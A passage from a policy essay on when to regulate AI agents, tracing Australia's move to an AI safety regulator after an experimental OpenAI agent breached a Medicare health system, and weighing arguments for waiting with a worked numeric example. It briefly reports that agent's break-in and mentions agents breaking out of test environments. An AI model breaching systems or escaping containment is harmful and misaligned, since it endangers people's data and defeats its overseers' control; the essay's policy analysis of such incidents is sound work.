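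The policy was already shifting by the time the breach became known. In July a minister, Andrew Charlton, still said that "every relevant agency and regulator" would handle AI safety, according to *Labor signals stronger approach to AI risks* (2026), a web page by the independent MP Kate Chaney. But the prime minister also announced an AI office in his own department, which the opposition dismissed as more bureaucracy (FBC News, *Just more bureaucracy*, 2026). In *AI Consumer safety priorities*, released the same month, the Australian Government promised a legal duty of care for AI companies and said it would examine how consumer law should treat shopping by agents. In August parliament set up a committee to review whether existing AI law was adequate (Baker McKenzie, *Australia charts a new course on AI regulation and policy*, 2026).

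After the breach, the government moved faster and chose a different structure. By September 25 it was considering mandatory reporting of security breaches (The Straits Times' *Australia steps up response to AI after OpenAI bot breaches health system* (2026)). On November 10 it announced a dedicated AI safety regulator. ABC News' *Australia to launch AI safety regulator after OpenAI's breach* (2026) says the regulator's standards would apply to every company that makes the most advanced models and wants to operate in Australia. These companies would have to manage serious risks and quickly report incidents, including AI behavior that conflicts with its developers' intentions.

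The regulator could also penalize companies that refuse independent checks of their models, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The government accepted all 18 recommendations of a review by the prime minister's department (PM&C), including one to consider a new crime of failing to prevent harm by an AI model. Accepting them doesn't commit the government to mandatory reporting. PM&C's *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident* only asks it to "consider" such a requirement and doesn't settle what companies would have to report or how soon. The government expects to introduce legislation in 2027.

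None of the six consumer measures would have prevented the breach. Nobody had bought or installed this agent, and a right to move its memory to a rival would have made no difference. The proposed standards mainly cover companies that develop advanced AI, while shopping agents remain part of the slower work on consumer law. The breach has made Australia much more likely to regulate AI developers early, but it may have done little for households that come to depend on an agent.

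It served as a warning while doing little harm. The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, called its direct effects minor. In the worked example, people suffer 20 units of harm before the legislature responds. If they suffered only 2, waiting would gain 15.8 with q at 0.9, well above the 10 from acting now. With q at 0.3, waiting would gain only 5.3, because an early warning doesn't help a legislature that can no longer act on it.

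A government also has to hear the warning. Australia learned of the breach because OpenAI searched its old records and chose to report what it found. Reporting rules can make governments less dependent on that choice. California passed a law in 2025 that requires large AI developers to report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days of discovering them, and the EU's AI Act requires the makers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents. In Britain, the parliamentary Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026), prompted in part by cases of agents breaking out of test environments, lists mandatory incident reporting and a "power to stop" among the gaps in British law.

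### The case for waiting

Regulating too early deprives people of benefits they would have had. If an agent saves a household $15 a month by cancelling unused subscriptions, a rule that delays the agent by two years costs the household $360. The loss may be much larger for someone who can't easily use a keyboard or fill in a form. People who lose out in these ways rarely feature in debates about regulation, because nobody can identify the subscriptions an agent would have cancelled.

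An early rule may also aim at the wrong harm, just as a law about cars written in the 1900s might have dealt mostly with dust. The worked example assumed that the rule would work. Suppose instead that it has only a 70 percent chance of preventing the harm, because legislators have to guess what the harm will be. With p at 0.2, the gain from acting now falls from 10 to 4, slightly less than the 4.2 from simply waiting. A legislature that knows very little about the danger therefore has a reasonable case for waiting, even if it expects to lose influence over the technology.

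The Medicare breach could lead to this kind of mistake, because politicians naturally write rules about the incident that made the news. That incident was a break-in by an experimental model, and it may be a poor guide to what goes wrong when a few million people use a grocery agent.

Rules can also protect the companies they were meant to restrain. If a license costs $2 million in legal fees and testing, a company with 100 million users pays 2 cents per user, while a newcomer with 100,000 users pays $20. Strict security rules could give a large shop a good excuse to keep out rivals' agents. The result might be two or three approved agents that nobody can challenge, which is also entrenchment. Portable memory has the opposite effect because it helps newcomers win customers.

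Adam Thierer, an American policy analyst, argues in his book *Permissionless Innovation* that people should be free to try new technologies by default, and that if problems develop, governments should deal with them mostly through existing law. The UK has taken roughly this approach to agents. *CMA focus on agentic AI and impact on consumers* (2026), by the law firm HSF Kramer, explains that British consumer law applies to what a company's agents do in the same way as to what its staff do, so a shop is responsible if its agent misleads a customer.

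According to Linklaters, the CMA has also done research while it waits, because the technology is new and its direction uncertain. On October 30, 2026, the CMA and the other three digital regulators published a joint statement on how existing law applies to personal agents, which the CMA's *Agentic AI and consumers* summarizes. This work should help the regulators recognize a problem early. It does less to help consumers leave an agent, because existing consumer law punishes deception and unfair terms, and an agent can become hard to leave just by being helpful for a long time.

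The arguments for waiting are strongest against licensing and other broad restrictions, which can do a lot of damage if legislators have misjudged the risk. They are weaker against requirements for portable memory, incident reporting and a way to use services without an agent. If agents turn out to be harmless or unpopular, these three measures will have imposed relatively little burden. They are also easier to introduce while 8 percent of adults use agents than after clinics have dismissed their receptionists and companies have designed their products around memories that can't be moved.

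A legislature that prefers to wait could decide in advance what evidence would lead it to regulate. It could track how many clinics, banks and public offices still accept phone calls, and how many of the people who try to switch agents succeed. If either number began to fall, the legislature would have a reason to act before the main harm appeared, without having to guess what that harm would be.
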